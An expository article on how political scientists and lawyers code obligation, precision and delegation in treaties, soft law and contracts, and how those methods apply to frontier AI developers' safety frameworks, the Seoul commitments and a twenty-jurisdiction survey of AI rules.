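# Coding Precision and Obligation in Treaties, Soft Law and Contracts, and Its Use on Frontier AI Safety Commitments

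## What treaty and contract coding measures

Coding a legal text means turning its wording into data. A researcher follows written instructions to record a category or number for each relevant feature of a treaty, declaration or contract, such as whether the parties must do something or should only try, how exactly the text describes what they must do, and who decides if they disagree about it. Political scientists use the results to study why governments choose firm wording in one agreement and loose wording in another, and whether the choice affects their later conduct. Economists and lawyers have developed related measures for contracts. Since 2023, AI developers have written frontier safety frameworks, in which they set out how they will assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models. These frameworks mix firm promises with vague or heavily qualified ones. Treaty coders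 have long experience with such mixtures, so researchers might apply their methods to the frameworks too.

### Units, codebooks and scores

A coder first has to choose a unit, the stretch of text that receives a code. It can be the whole document, a provision (an article or numbered paragraph) or a single sentence. Koremenos and Hong (2012), in *Explaining Away the Human Rights Dummy*, compared whole agreements, using a random sample of international agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. They found that the human rights agreements were more likely to be imprecise than the others and had more reservations, the statements by which a state exempts itself from part of an agreement when it joins. One code per agreement is enough for that comparison, but finding out whether the duties themselves are vague, or only the reporting procedures, requires coding each provision.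 A computer that searches for vague words can work sentence by sentence.

The next step is to write the codebook, the instructions that coders follow when assigning codes. A usable codebook settles awkward cases in advance. If 1 means that a provision states a duty and 0 means that it does not, coders need to know how to code "shall endeavour to", which is worded as a duty but expresses only an intention. Researchers often have two or more people code the same passages independently and then report intercoder agreement, which is how often the coders assign the same code, usually corrected for matches expected by chance. Poor agreement may mean that the instructions are unclear or that the text supports more than one reading.

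The codes for individual provisions must then be combined into a score, and the result depends on the method. If a declaration has nine exhortations and one unconditional ban, its average obligation is low but its maximum is the highest possible. Both figures are correct, so anyone who uses the score needs to know whether it is an average or a maximum.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

The vocabulary for this coding comes largely from *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000). Abbott, Keohane and colleagues wanted to avoid defining law as whatever a sovereign can enforce by coercion. Without a world government, almost nothing between states would count as law under that definition, and many scholars of international relations had disregarded international law for this reason. *Introduction* (Goldstein, Kahler and colleagues), the opening article of the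 same journal issue, describes gaps in both fields. Legal scholars had chronicled the spread of international courts without explaining why governments set them up. Political scientists had shown how cooperation could last without legal form, so they had little to offer on why states sometimes insist on it.

Abbott and colleagues proposed to describe the features of an arrangement and leave coercion out of the definition. They picked three.

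- **Obligation** is how far a text commits its parties to be bound. At one end stands an unconditional duty, at the other an explicit statement that nothing is binding.
- **Precision** is how narrowly a text limits reasonable disagreement about what conduct it requires, permits or forbids.
- **Delegation** is how much authority third parties, such as courts, arbitrators or international organisations, have to interpret, apply, enforce or add to the rules.

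A binding rule has legal consequences even without a sovereign to enforce it. A state that breaks one incurs legal responsibility and may owe reparation. The injured state can bring a legal claim or, within limits, retaliate. Both sides have to argue from the text, purpose and history of the rule, and neither can justify a breach by saying that the rule no longer suits it. Under a non-binding declaration, a state can still complain and apply political pressure, but it has no legal claim. Abbott and colleagues admit that more research was needed on whether this difference changes behaviour much, at least where no strong court is available. As indirect evidence that it does, they point to the great care states take over how they frame their agreements.

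Obligation, precision and delegation are matters of degree, and each can vary independently of the others. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property is high on all three. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water is binding and quite precise but delegates almost no authority. The 1975 Helsinki Final Act, an East–West accord on security and cooperation in Europe, is moderately precise and explicitly not binding. Legalization is the combined degree of the three, and rating each as high or low gives eight types. Hard law is high on all three, or at least on obligation and delegation, while soft law is weaker on one or more.

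Abbott and colleagues deliberately left compliance and content out of their definition of legalization. If a high score already meant that states obeyed, nobody could use it to test whether legalized agreements improve compliance. Because content is also excluded, a conference declaration and a treaty whose substance is identical, word for word, can differ completely in legalization. A treaty can also bind its parties firmly and precisely to do very little, so a high score does not show that an agreement is demanding.

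The article supplied a vocabulary and some suggested indicators, but not a finished coding instrument. Abbott and colleagues call their definition a working one and concede that no one can fully operationalize any of the three dimensions. Later researchers have had to write their own codebooks.

Obligation and precision need separate codes because a provision can be strong on one and weak on the other. Suppose that under one trade agreement "the parties shall substantially increase exports", that under another "the parties endeavor to increase exports by 20 percent", and that exports then rise by 5 percent. A party to the first agreement had a real duty, but it can maintain that 5 percent is substantial, and nothing in the wording proves it wrong. A party to the second clearly fell short of the target, but it undertook only to try, so others will struggle to show a breach, though they may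 doubt its good faith and trust it less next time. A single score for "strength" might well rate the two provisions equally, even though a drafter would strengthen the first by adding a number and the second by adding "shall".

### Rules and standards

Precision overlaps with an older legal distinction between rules and standards. "Do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour" is a rule, because it settles in advance what conduct is allowed. "Do not drive recklessly" is a standard, which leaves that judgement until afterwards, when someone considers the particular driver, road and weather. Typically, legislatures decide what a rule allows and courts decide what a standard allows. Many legal texts use both. The founding treaty of the European Economic Community banned price-fixing agreements between firms, a practice the drafters could name in advance. It also included a general ban on agreements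 that distort competition, because the drafters could not foresee every harmful scheme, and it left the European Court to work out what that ban covered.

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) argued that whether a rule or a standard is better depends partly on cost. Rules typically cost more to create, because someone has to work out their content beforehand. Standards tend to cost more to use, because people must predict how a court will interpret them and the court must then decide. Suppose a rule costs 100 to draft and 1 per application, while a standard costs 20 to draft and 5 per application. Then *n* applications cost 100 + *n* under the rule and 20 + 5*n* under the standard, so the rule is cheaper after 20 applications. This favours rules for frequent conduct, such as speed limits for everyday driving, and standards for conduct that seldom recurs. Kaplow also argued that when people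 can easily find out what a rule means for an act they are considering, they are more likely to follow it than a standard whose content is determined only after they act.

*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) distinguishes between how finely a law separates kinds of behaviour and when the law gets its detail, before people act or afterwards. Coders can easily confuse the two. A speed limit is much simpler than a tax code, but both settle matters beforehand. The precision scale that Abbott and colleagues suggest puts determinate rules at the top and standards near the bottom, so it mostly measures how much the drafters settled in advance, and length and technical detail are poor proxies for that.

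A precise rule can constrain behavior less than a vague one. Abbott and colleagues give the example of drivers who normally go 50 miles per hour and take "slowly" to mean 10 miles per hour less than that. A speed limit of 55 would not slow them down, but a sign reading "drive slowly" would bring them down to 40.

Much then depends on who decides what a standard requires. National legal systems can use phrases like "due care" because courts give them meaning through precedent over the years. Such courts are scarcer between states, and Goldstein and colleagues note that governments usually interpret for themselves the vague norms that apply to their own conduct. A standard without delegation therefore leaves governments close to full discretion. Even a regulator with full powers has difficulty setting standards when the regulated parties are few and large. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser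 (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, modelled an agency that observes what firms do, infers their compliance costs and sets its requirements accordingly. Firms that are large relative to the market choose their conduct partly to influence the standard they will face, which they cannot do when a rule is fixed beforehand. Kotowski and colleagues discuss financial regulation, but the concern applies readily to frontier AI, where a handful of developers produce most of the evidence about what is feasible.

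### Who writes the document, and who can change it

States negotiate treaties, consent to them, and normally need one another's agreement to amend them. Soft-law instruments, such as the Helsinki Final Act or the OECD's guidelines for multinational enterprises, also come from governments or international organisations, which can usually revise them without ratification. A contract is an agreement between two or more parties that a court will enforce, and ordinarily no party can rewrite it alone. Economists call contracts incomplete because no drafter foresees every circumstance. A frontier safety framework, by contrast, is written by a single developer, who can change it without anyone else's agreement. METR's *Published company policies*, an index kept by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, from the first in September 2023 to version 3.4. Five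 of the nine date from February 2026 or later.

A state that wants room to leave a treaty needs a clause that allows it, and a coder can find and score that clause. A developer that finds its framework inconvenient can instead publish a new version. All twelve frameworks surveyed in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) contain provisions on updating, so the power to revise is at least visible in the text. But a reader who coded one version sentence by sentence could score it high on obligation and miss how easily the developer might drop the duty from the next.

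### The Seoul commitments

Most of these frameworks respond to the same pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The governments of the United Kingdom and the Republic of Korea announced at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024 that 16 companies had agreed to the commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the companies, which include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

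The text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an archive of AI governance documents, has eight numbered paragraphs under three intended outcomes. The first outcome, effective risk management, takes up five of them:

- Companies will assess the risks of their models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
- They will set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, check whether a model has crossed them, and explain how they chose them.
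- They will describe the safety and security measures that are to keep risks below the thresholds.
- They will lay down what happens if a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme, they commit not to develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation can keep the risks below it.
- They will keep investing in their ability to do these things.

The second outcome is accountability, for which companies will assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources. The third is transparency, for which they will report publicly on implementation, except where this would increase risk or disclose sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. They will also explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the risks and the framework.

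The commitments contain no thresholds. Each company sets its own, with input from "trusted actors", under the general requirement that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached them. In legal terms the Seoul text is a standard, which the companies fill in by writing frameworks that may then contain rules. The coding result also depends heavily on the unit of analysis. In the opening passage, the commitments are voluntary and the companies' approaches "may evolve", provided that they publish updates with reasons. A coder treating the document as a whole would therefore have to record weak obligation, while one working paragraph by paragraph would also record the promise not to develop or deploy, which is some of the firmest language that any AI company has signed.

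The first framework appeared in September 2023, and a few developers were already publishing them when the Seoul summit made the practice a shared commitment. Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to twenty. By December 2025, twelve had published a framework, and *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives the same count. Six others, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had published none by late 2025, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had issued a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The Seoul text sets no penalty for missing the deadline.

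A California statute of 29 September 2025, SB 53, now requires the largest developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. The summary in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) mentions civil penalties for violations. Developers can still revise their frameworks, but the law firm DLA Piper (2025) explains that they must review them at least once a year and, within 30 days of a "material modification", publish the new version with a justification. The statute does not define "material modification". A coder who reads only the framework will therefore miss the part of the obligation that comes from the statute.

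Developers still largely choose what their frameworks contain. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading developers had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but judged that these still had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority. The missing thresholds are a lack of precision, and the missing audits are a lack of delegation. Decision authority is harder to code because it presumably concerns who inside the company can stop a release, and a scheme that treats each state as a single party has no code for that.

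## Coding obligation: how firmly a text binds

Coding obligation means looking at the whole document as well as the sentence, and keeping the two kinds of evidence separate. Familiar verbs, such as "shall" for a duty and "should" for a recommendation, make obligation look like the easiest of the three dimensions to code. But "shall" also appears in declarations that bind nobody, and some treaties in force require only effort from their parties.

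### The six-step scale

Abbott and colleagues divided the range from an unconditional duty to an explicit refusal to be bound into six steps.

| Step, from firmest to weakest | Example | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional duty, with signs that the parties meant to be legally bound | Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, Article 24 | A mission's archives and documents "shall be inviolable at any time and wherever they may be" |
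| Political treaty with implicit conditions | Binding treaties that states do not expect one another to keep if interests or circumstances change | None, because the condition is unwritten |
| Reservations, contingent duties and escape clauses | Framework Convention on Climate Change | Parties first consider their "specific national and regional development priorities, objectives, and circumstances" |
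| Hortatory duty | Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Article IV | Members "endeavor" to adopt certain economic policies and "seek to promote" stability |
| Norms from a body without law-making authority; recommendations and guidelines | Rio Declaration on Environment and Development (1992), Principle 11 | "States shall enact effective environmental legislation" |
| Explicit refusal to be legally bound | Forest Principles (1992) | The title begins "Non-Legally Binding Authoritative Statement of Principles" |

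Article 24 ranks at the top partly because it uses the word "shall", but also because the states behind the Vienna Convention chose the title "Convention", required ratification and registration with the United Nations, and set out how the new rules relate to older customary law. Abbott and colleagues treat all of this as evidence that the parties meant to bind themselves. The governments at Helsinki gave equally formal evidence of the opposite when they specified that their Final Act could not be registered with the UN, which signalled that it was not a treaty. If the parties give no indication either way, lawyers presume that a significant agreement between states is binding. A coder cannot apply this presumption to a document that a company has published about its own plans.

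A political treaty is hard to code from its text alone because the condition on its obligation exists only in what governments expect of one another. A coder who reads only the text will give the treaty the top score, so in practice the scale has five levels when coded from text.

The scale also mixes features of a sentence, such as hortatory wording, with features of the body that adopted the document, such as a lack of law-making authority. The Rio Declaration fits in two places on the scale, because Principle 11 is worded as unconditionally as Article 24 but comes from a UN conference with no agreed power to make law. A single code from one to six would not show whether the wording or the lack of authority had lowered the score.

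Even the order of the steps is debatable in places. Escape clauses rank above hortatory duties, yet a state that has promised to "endeavor" must still make a good-faith effort, while one that has used an escape clause to leave a treaty owes nothing further under it. The steps are best treated as rough ranks, and averaging them as if they were evenly spaced would be hard to defend.

### Escape clauses and contingent duties

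Drafters can soften a binding duty in two main ways without changing the verb. They can write a contingent duty, which applies only after a condition is met. The climate convention, for example, requires parties to take various actions to limit greenhouse gases, but only after considering their own priorities and circumstances. Drafters can also add an escape clause, which leaves the duty fully in force until a party invokes the exception.

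Escape clauses vary widely in how much they weaken an obligation. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a state may interfere with certain rights in the interest of national security or to prevent disorder "when necessary in a democratic society". It may go further in wartime or in another emergency "threatening the life of the nation". These exceptions are drafted quite precisely, and a government that invokes one has to justify its use to a court.

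Most arms control agreements repeat a clause from the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963. A party may withdraw "if it decides" that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject "have jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". Lawyers call such a clause self-judging, because the party that wants to leave decides whether it has grounds to. Abbott and colleagues observe that this makes the clause softer than the European exceptions. They add that the drafters meant it as a restraint, since without it states might have claimed a right to withdraw for any reason. The Outer Space Treaty and the convention on settling investment disputes simply let a party leave after a notice period.

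A coder who records only whether a treaty has an escape clause would give all of these the same mark. The coding is more informative if it records three facts about each clause: what triggers it, who decides whether the trigger has occurred, and how much notice the party must give. A company's framework can be coded in the same way. For example, some AI frameworks have competitor clauses that let a developer relax its safeguards if a rival goes ahead without comparable ones, which again raises the question of who decides whether that has happened.

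Some exceptions do not appear in the treaty itself. International law supplies general defences, including consent, self-defence and necessity, and a treaty may stop being binding if important conditions change materially. Because these rules apply to treaties generally, they do not help to rank one treaty against another. Reservations do help, because each state files its own. For example, Pakistan joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights with a reservation refusing to recognise the authority of the committee that monitors it, then withdrew that reservation in 2011. The withdrawal changed Pakistan's obligations without changing the covenant's text. An obligation score that takes reservations into account therefore applies only to a particular state at a particular date.

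### Legal status and wording

The Rio example suggests recording the legal status of the instrument separately from the wording of the provision. The instrument might be a treaty in force, a statute, a regulator's guidance or a declaration, and the provision might use "must", "should" or "may".

Binding instruments often use soft wording. The Charter of the United Nations is a treaty, but the textbook *International Human Rights* points out that even Article 56, which covers what member states will do for human rights, lacks "the language of obligation". Parties to the covenant on economic, social and cultural rights must "take steps" towards "achieving progressively the full realization" of those rights. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer is also binding, but Abbott and colleagues describe most of its substantive commitments as general or even hortatory.

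Non-binding texts often use firm wording too. The UN General Assembly has no formal legislative power, but many of its declarations set out norms in the language of law. If governments adapt their conduct and expectations to a declaration over time, its content may become part of customary law or a later treaty. Advocates sometimes argue that a declaration has immediate legal effect because it codifies existing custom, but other governments dispute this. A coder can avoid taking sides by recording the declaration's status at adoption and noting later changes separately.

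Coders should also avoid inferring legal status from firmness of wording, or the reverse. According to Abbott and colleagues, the US State Department's manual treats very general undertakings with no criteria for performance as a frequent sign that the parties did not intend to be legally bound. This is sensible legal advice, but if coders classify vaguely worded agreements as non-binding and then compare the two groups, they will find firmer wording in the binding agreements partly because they sorted them that way. They can instead base the status code on formal features such as ratification and registration, which do not depend on the wording.

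### Strong and precise duties in human rights treaties

Comparing texts with the same legal status is one way to isolate the effect of wording. The ten core global human rights treaties are all binding. In *Do Human Rights Treaty Obligations Matter for Ratification?*, Mulesky, Sandholtz and Zvobgo (2024) examined whether states are slower to join the treaties that require more of them.

Two coders independently coded each treaty at the lowest level available, which was sometimes a whole article but more often a paragraph or sub-paragraph. They followed detailed instructions, and the principal investigator settled their disagreements. An obligation counted as "demanding" if it was strong, was precise and required domestic action. Because 91 percent of all obligations met the last condition, strength and precision mostly determined which ones counted. Each treaty's score was its number of demanding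 obligations.

*Do Human Rights Treaty Obligations Matter?* (Mulesky and Sandholtz 2019), an earlier version of the study, found that fifteen more demanding obligations cut the likelihood of ratification by nearly 20 percent, about as much as a change from democracy to autocracy. It used event history analysis to estimate how likely states that had not yet ratified a treaty were to do so at each point in time. The result held after controlling for other features of the treaties, the states and the international setting. In the 2024 article, Mulesky and colleagues also found that demanding treaties attracted fewer ratifications without reservations.

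The finding is plausible, but the data cover only ten treaties, despite including hundreds of state decisions. Other differences between the demanding treaties and the rest, such as an unpopular subject, could produce part of the effect, and statistical controls are of limited use with so few texts. The score is also a count, so a treaty can score higher simply because it is longer. Because the measure combines strength and precision, it cannot show whether governments are avoiding firm verbs or exact descriptions.

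Reservations offer a finer test, because a state can reserve against one paragraph and accept the next. In *Reserving Rights*, Zvobgo, Sandholtz and Mulesky (2020) recorded reservations to the same ten treaties by article and paragraph, and found that states were more likely to enter them against demanding provisions. An updated version of the data has 1,013 reservations in 77,821 observations, a rate of about 1.3 percent. Researchers can use these data to compare paragraphs within a treaty, which holds the treaty's subject, length and monitoring body constant. Together the two studies suggest that governments read the wording closely and see strong, precise duties as burdensome, which could not have been detected by coding only whether a text was a treaty or a declaration.

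### General-purpose AI rules in twenty jurisdictions

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, August 2026) codes status and wording separately for AI rules that vary in both. It surveys the European Union and nineteen other jurisdictions, including Brazil, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom. None of the twenty hosts a developer of the most advanced models. The study covers rules on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform many tasks, in four areas: assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting and monitoring dangerous uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents.

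The researchers first checked whether each document was relevant. To qualify, it had to define general-purpose AI or a recognised subclass such as generative AI, or contain provisions responding to risks specific to such AI. Unless it was a national strategy or similar document, it also had to direct an identified actor to do something. The researchers then made one record for each relevant section, copied the text word for word, and coded who bore the obligation and how it was worded, with the document's legal tier in a separate field. If a completed search of a jurisdiction found nothing in one of the four areas, they recorded a confirmed absence. The dataset contains 382 provisions from 101 instruments, plus 205 confirmed absences.

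Claude Opus, an AI model made by Anthropic, proposed codes for 471 of these 587 records, and a researcher checked every field against the original text. Outside experts then reviewed the findings for each jurisdiction. These safeguards are useful, but a researcher who checks a proposed code may be inclined to accept it. The check is therefore weaker evidence of reliability than having a second coder start from a blank form, as in the human rights study.

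| Wording code | Provisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "Should", from a body without enforcement powers | 126 | 33% |
| "Should", from a body with enforcement powers | 55 | 14% |
| "Must" | 94 | 25% |
| Standing mandate of a public body | 27 | 7% |
| Prohibition, such as "shall not" | 64 | 17% |
| Duty to report | 9 | 2% |
| "May" | 7 | 2% |

Only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22 percent, are in binding law. The EU and Brazil account for 44 of them, and ten jurisdictions have none. Firm wording is much more common than binding law. Most of the 94 "must" requirements are outside binding law, as are at least 100 of the provisions coded as a "must", a mandate or a prohibition, even assuming that every binding provision has one of those codes. Some of these come from bills in Kenya, Chile, Brazil and Nigeria that would impose mandatory duties on AI providers but have not been passed, so counting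 verbs alone would make these countries look like stricter regulators than they are.

The two fields are slightly less independent than Schwab and colleagues suggest. Whether a "should" counts as enforceable depends on the powers of the body that issued it, so the code for wording also reflects a fact about the institution. Merging the two rows back into 181 recommendations gives a measure of wording alone.

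Schwab and colleagues also found that five of the 20 hard-law instruments define general-purpose AI or an equivalent term, compared with 37 of the other 81. They conclude that governments define general-purpose AI most precisely where precision matters least. Because there are only 20 hard-law instruments, however, the difference would disappear if four more of them had included a definition. A missing definition also does not always make a law vague. Many of the hard-law instruments are criminal, electoral or online-safety laws, which can describe forbidden conduct exactly without defining the class of model involved.

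Firmly worded rules can also lack effective supervision. Of the 39 absolute prohibitions, 27 (69 percent) name no mechanism for detecting a breach, compared with 56 percent of all 127 prohibitions. Absolute prohibitions tend to appear in criminal statutes and ethics charters, which rely on complaints or ordinary policing. Conditional prohibitions mostly belong to administrative regimes that already have a supervisor. They rank lower on the scale of Abbott and colleagues, but someone is more likely to notice a breach.

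Coding by legal status can also miss pressure to comply with non-binding texts. Japan has no binding law in the dataset, but its 2026 guideline on government purchases of generative AI contains requirements that suppliers must meet to sell to the state. An expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies there understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that ignores the central bank's guidance note risks its licence, although the note is formally soft law. Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that their coding could not have detected this pressure without interviews and expert review.

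The survey leaves out voluntary commitments by companies, on the ground that a company has no mandate to govern. Neither the Seoul commitments nor the developers' own frameworks are in the data, so the 22 percent does not measure how firmly developers bind themselves. Coding status separately from wording would still be useful for those documents, but most company frameworks have the same voluntary status, so nearly all the variation would come from the wording. The main exceptions would be the frameworks of developers covered by a statute such as California's SB 53.

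### Where modal verbs mislead

When a coder has to rely mainly on a text's wording, the verbs need careful reading. One speaker at a Canadian parliamentary hearing, quoted by openparliament.ca (2013), said that treaties use "shall" for binding obligations and "undertake to" or "are encouraged to" for everything else. This rule works for many texts but fails on some important ones. For example, GI-ESCR, a human rights organisation, lists a clause of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights with the operative words "undertake to guarantee" under "immediate obligations".

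"Shall" does not always mark a duty, either. Under the withdrawal clause in arms control treaties, a state "shall", as an exercise of its sovereignty, have "the right to withdraw". A search for "shall" would record that clause as an obligation, although it is the main way out of the treaty. Article 24 of the Vienna Convention does impose a duty, but its grammatical subject is "archives and documents", so a coder has to work out that the duty falls mainly on the host state. The same problems arise with software that extracts modal verbs from contracts.

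"Will" can express a promise or a prediction. To tell which, a coder can ask whether the company would have broken its word if the thing never happened. It would have if it wrote "We will test every model before release", which is a promise, but not if it wrote "future models will be more capable", which is a prediction. "We will strengthen our safeguards as the science matures" is harder to code, because the company controls its safeguards but not the science. The answer depends on who decides that the science has matured, so the sentence is probably best coded as a contingent duty. A further complication is that diplomats often choose "will" over "shall" in memoranda that they do not want to bind their governments.

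"May" can express permission or possibility. "The inspectors may enter the site" grants a right, while "the model may assist an attacker" describes a risk. Abbott and colleagues note that agreements usually write authorisations as rights, using "may", but their scale has no step for authorisations. Coding one as a weak duty would be wrong, because the inspectors' right to enter can impose a strict duty on the site's owner. The Seoul commitments' statement that companies' approaches "may evolve" is both a prediction that the approaches will change and permission for the companies to change them.

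A "must" can also require either a result or a process. Most AI prohibitions in the EU and Brazil use "shall not" or similar words, so a provider that does the forbidden thing is in breach. Prohibitions in Japan and Taiwan more often require steps to reduce a harm, and a provider that takes those steps has met its obligation even if the harm occurs. Both kinds of duty should get a high code for obligation, but readers of the results need to know which kind each code reflects.

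Conditions can leave little of a duty to enforce, even when the verb is unchanged. Under Article 4 of the Convention on the Rights of the Child, states "shall" take measures for economic, social and cultural rights "to the maximum extent of their available resources". This leaves something to enforce, because outsiders can examine a government's budget. The Seoul commitments call for risk assessment before and during training "as appropriate", which leaves much less to enforce, because the company decides what is appropriate and nobody has the authority to overrule it. Schwab and colleagues excluded the most extreme cases, which were documents outside the strategy category that contained only aspirational or doubly conditional language, or that merely described what companies already do.

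Schwab and colleagues are stricter about deadlines than they need to be. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and they argue that a duty with no stated period has no point at which anyone can breach it. But a regulator or court can find that a particular delay was undue. The duty is therefore a standard, and should be coded as imprecise rather than non-binding.

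Sometimes the condition is in another document. South Korea's framework act on AI exempts systems developed and used solely for national defence or security, "as prescribed by Presidential Decree", and a separate decree settles what the exemption covers. A coder who reads only the act cannot tell how broad the exemption is.

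## Coding precision by human readers

A precision code records how much uncertainty a text leaves about what it requires. For example, a company that must report an incident "without undue delay" may not know how many days it has. Coders can't check their judgment of precision against a formal record such as ratification or registration. Some researchers have asked trained readers for an overall rating, while others check for a narrower feature, such as a numerical target in a treaty.

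### The five-step scale

Abbott and colleagues divide precision into five steps, according to how much interpretation the wording needs. They discuss examples separately and don't say which step each one belongs to, so the pairings in this table are debatable.

| Step, from most to least precise | Example | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Determinate rule, with only narrow issues of interpretation | The Treaty of Rome's ban on agreements between firms that "fix purchase or selling prices" | Little beyond what counts as an agreement |
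| Substantial but limited issues of interpretation | The European Convention on Human Rights, which allows wider restrictions in an emergency "threatening the life of the nation" | How grave the emergency must be |
| Broad areas of discretion | Commercial treaties under which states must create "favorable conditions" for investment | Which policies to adopt, and how favourable they must be |
| Standard, meaningful only with reference to specific situations | The ban on "conspiracies in restraint of trade" in the Sherman Act, a US competition law | Whether a particular arrangement restrains trade |
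| Impossible to determine whether conduct complies | The labour side agreement to the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), under which parties must "provide for high labor standards" | Nearly everything, including what the standards should be high in comparison with |

The third and fourth steps are hard to tell apart because they use different criteria. "Broad areas of discretion" describes how much room the parties have, and "standards" describes when somebody settles the meaning. "Favorable conditions" is arguably also a standard, so a coder could defend either code. Abbott and colleagues admit that ranking formulations by precision is difficult "except in a gross sense".

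Codes at the bottom of the scale depend on which conduct the coder has in mind. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the parties must "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race. A state that refused every invitation to talk would plainly be in breach, but one that attends every meeting and concedes nothing is much harder to judge. If some coders imagine the first state and others the second, they will give the same article different codes. The codebook can prevent this by telling coders to consider the disputes likely to arise.

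Precision also applies to sets of rules, which should not contradict one another. Suppose one article requires a government to publish all inspection results and another forbids it to release commercial data. Each article is exact, but a government whose results contain commercial data would not know which to follow. A coder who scores each provision separately would rate both articles highly and miss the conflict.

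### A random sample of treaties

Barbara Koremenos, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, used trained readers to rate the precision of whole agreements. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2009) describes the dataset, which draws on the United Nations Treaty Series, where governments had by then registered more than 50,000 agreements. Koremenos listed those under the headings for economics, the environment, human rights and security, put each list in random order and applied five exclusion rules. The 2009 version has 145 agreements (71 on economics, 25 on the environment, 24 on human rights and 25 on security), all from a collection that at the time went up only to 1986.

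Random sampling avoids studying only famous treaties, but Koremenos excluded agreements too vague to contain even potential criteria for judging performance. These are roughly the agreements that would fall on the lowest step of the scale above, so the data probably understate how common vague agreements are.

The coders trained for nine months, taking two semester-long courses with Koremenos, and then answered more than 500 questions about each agreement. The question on precision has four possible answers, and Koremenos gives an example of each:

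- **Very precise:** a 1982 tax treaty between Italy and Australia, which defines the different kinds of tax and gives criteria for deciding where a person or business is resident.
- **Somewhat precise:** a 1983 agreement between Canada and Denmark on the marine environment. It sets out what each side must do about environmental hazards, but makes some duties subject to national laws or understandings about confidentiality.
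- **Somewhat vague:** a 1975 convention on migrant workers, which gives states plenty of direction but also uses sweeping phrases such as "adopt all necessary measures".
- **Very vague:** the Genocide Convention of 1948. Its definition of the crime leaves unclear whether political or social groups have protection, and states still dispute whether the duty to prevent genocide can require military intervention.

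The last example shows that a precision score is a poor guide to an agreement's importance. The scores also partly reflect obligation, because Koremenos treats both detail and clearly stated "shall/shall nots" as signs of precision. A coder who follows that guidance might rate "shall substantially increase exports" as more precise than "should substantially increase exports", although both are equally vague about the size of the increase.

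At least two coders read each agreement independently, relying on its text rather than guesses about what the negotiators meant. Koremenos then settled any disagreements in consultation with them. Because precision takes more judgement than most of the questions, a third person went through the whole sample coding only precision. This was sensible because someone who answers hundreds of questions about one treaty before starting the next can easily shift their standard for "somewhat vague". Koremenos has also published the data and codebooks for each chapter of the later book, listed in *Data Files*, so other researchers can rerun the analysis.

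### What predicted vague wording

*(Re)discovering the continent* (Koremenos 2016) reports that the average agreement in the sample is "somewhat precise". Precision differs greatly by subject, however. In *(Im)precision and reservations*, Koremenos (2016) reports that only 2 percent of the economics agreements use very or somewhat vague language, compared with almost 40 percent of the human rights agreements. Koremenos argues that imprecision depends on the number of states involved and the problems they are trying to solve together, and rejects the explanation that governments do not take human rights agreements seriously. Once the analysis controls for these two factors, an agreement's subject loses much or all of its explanatory power.

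A distribution problem arises when states would all gain from cooperating but prefer different terms. In the 2009 data, coders found one in 67 percent of the human rights agreements and 14 percent of the economics agreements. States were also unsure of one another's preferences in 37 percent of the human rights agreements and none of the economics agreements. Governments that cannot agree on exact terms may still be able to agree on vague ones, so human rights agreements could be vaguer simply because these problems arise more often when states negotiate them.

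The argument is persuasive, but the evidence for it has two weaknesses. First, if the sample has only 24 human rights agreements, as in the 2009 version, 40 percent would be about ten treaties, which is not many for separating the effects of several related causes. Second, identifying the problems takes judgement. Koremenos had different people code the problems and the design, so that nobody would adjust one to fit the other, but those who coded the problems inferred them partly from the agreement's goals. Someone who reads a loosely worded goal may well conclude that the states were uncertain about what they wanted, which could explain some of the correlation.

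Koremenos also found that the less precise agreements were more likely to delegate dispute settlement. This fits the idea that states leave wording open when they expect a court or arbitrator to fill in the details later.

### Clause lists and numerical targets

Researchers can look for specific features that make a text more precise instead of giving it an overall rating. This approach suits bilateral investment treaties because they cover similar subjects and, together with related agreements, number close to 3,000. An arbitrator has a great deal to decide when a treaty only promises "fair and equitable treatment", and less when it also defines the phrase or lists the kinds of government action that count as expropriation.

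Political economists have used such clauses to build an index of legal precision. Their software searched for the clauses, allowing for small differences in wording, and they calibrated it against hand-scored treaties. They found that investment treaties had become much more precise over time and concluded that capital-exporting countries had driven the change. These countries had seen how arbitrators interpreted the older wording, sometimes in claims brought against them.

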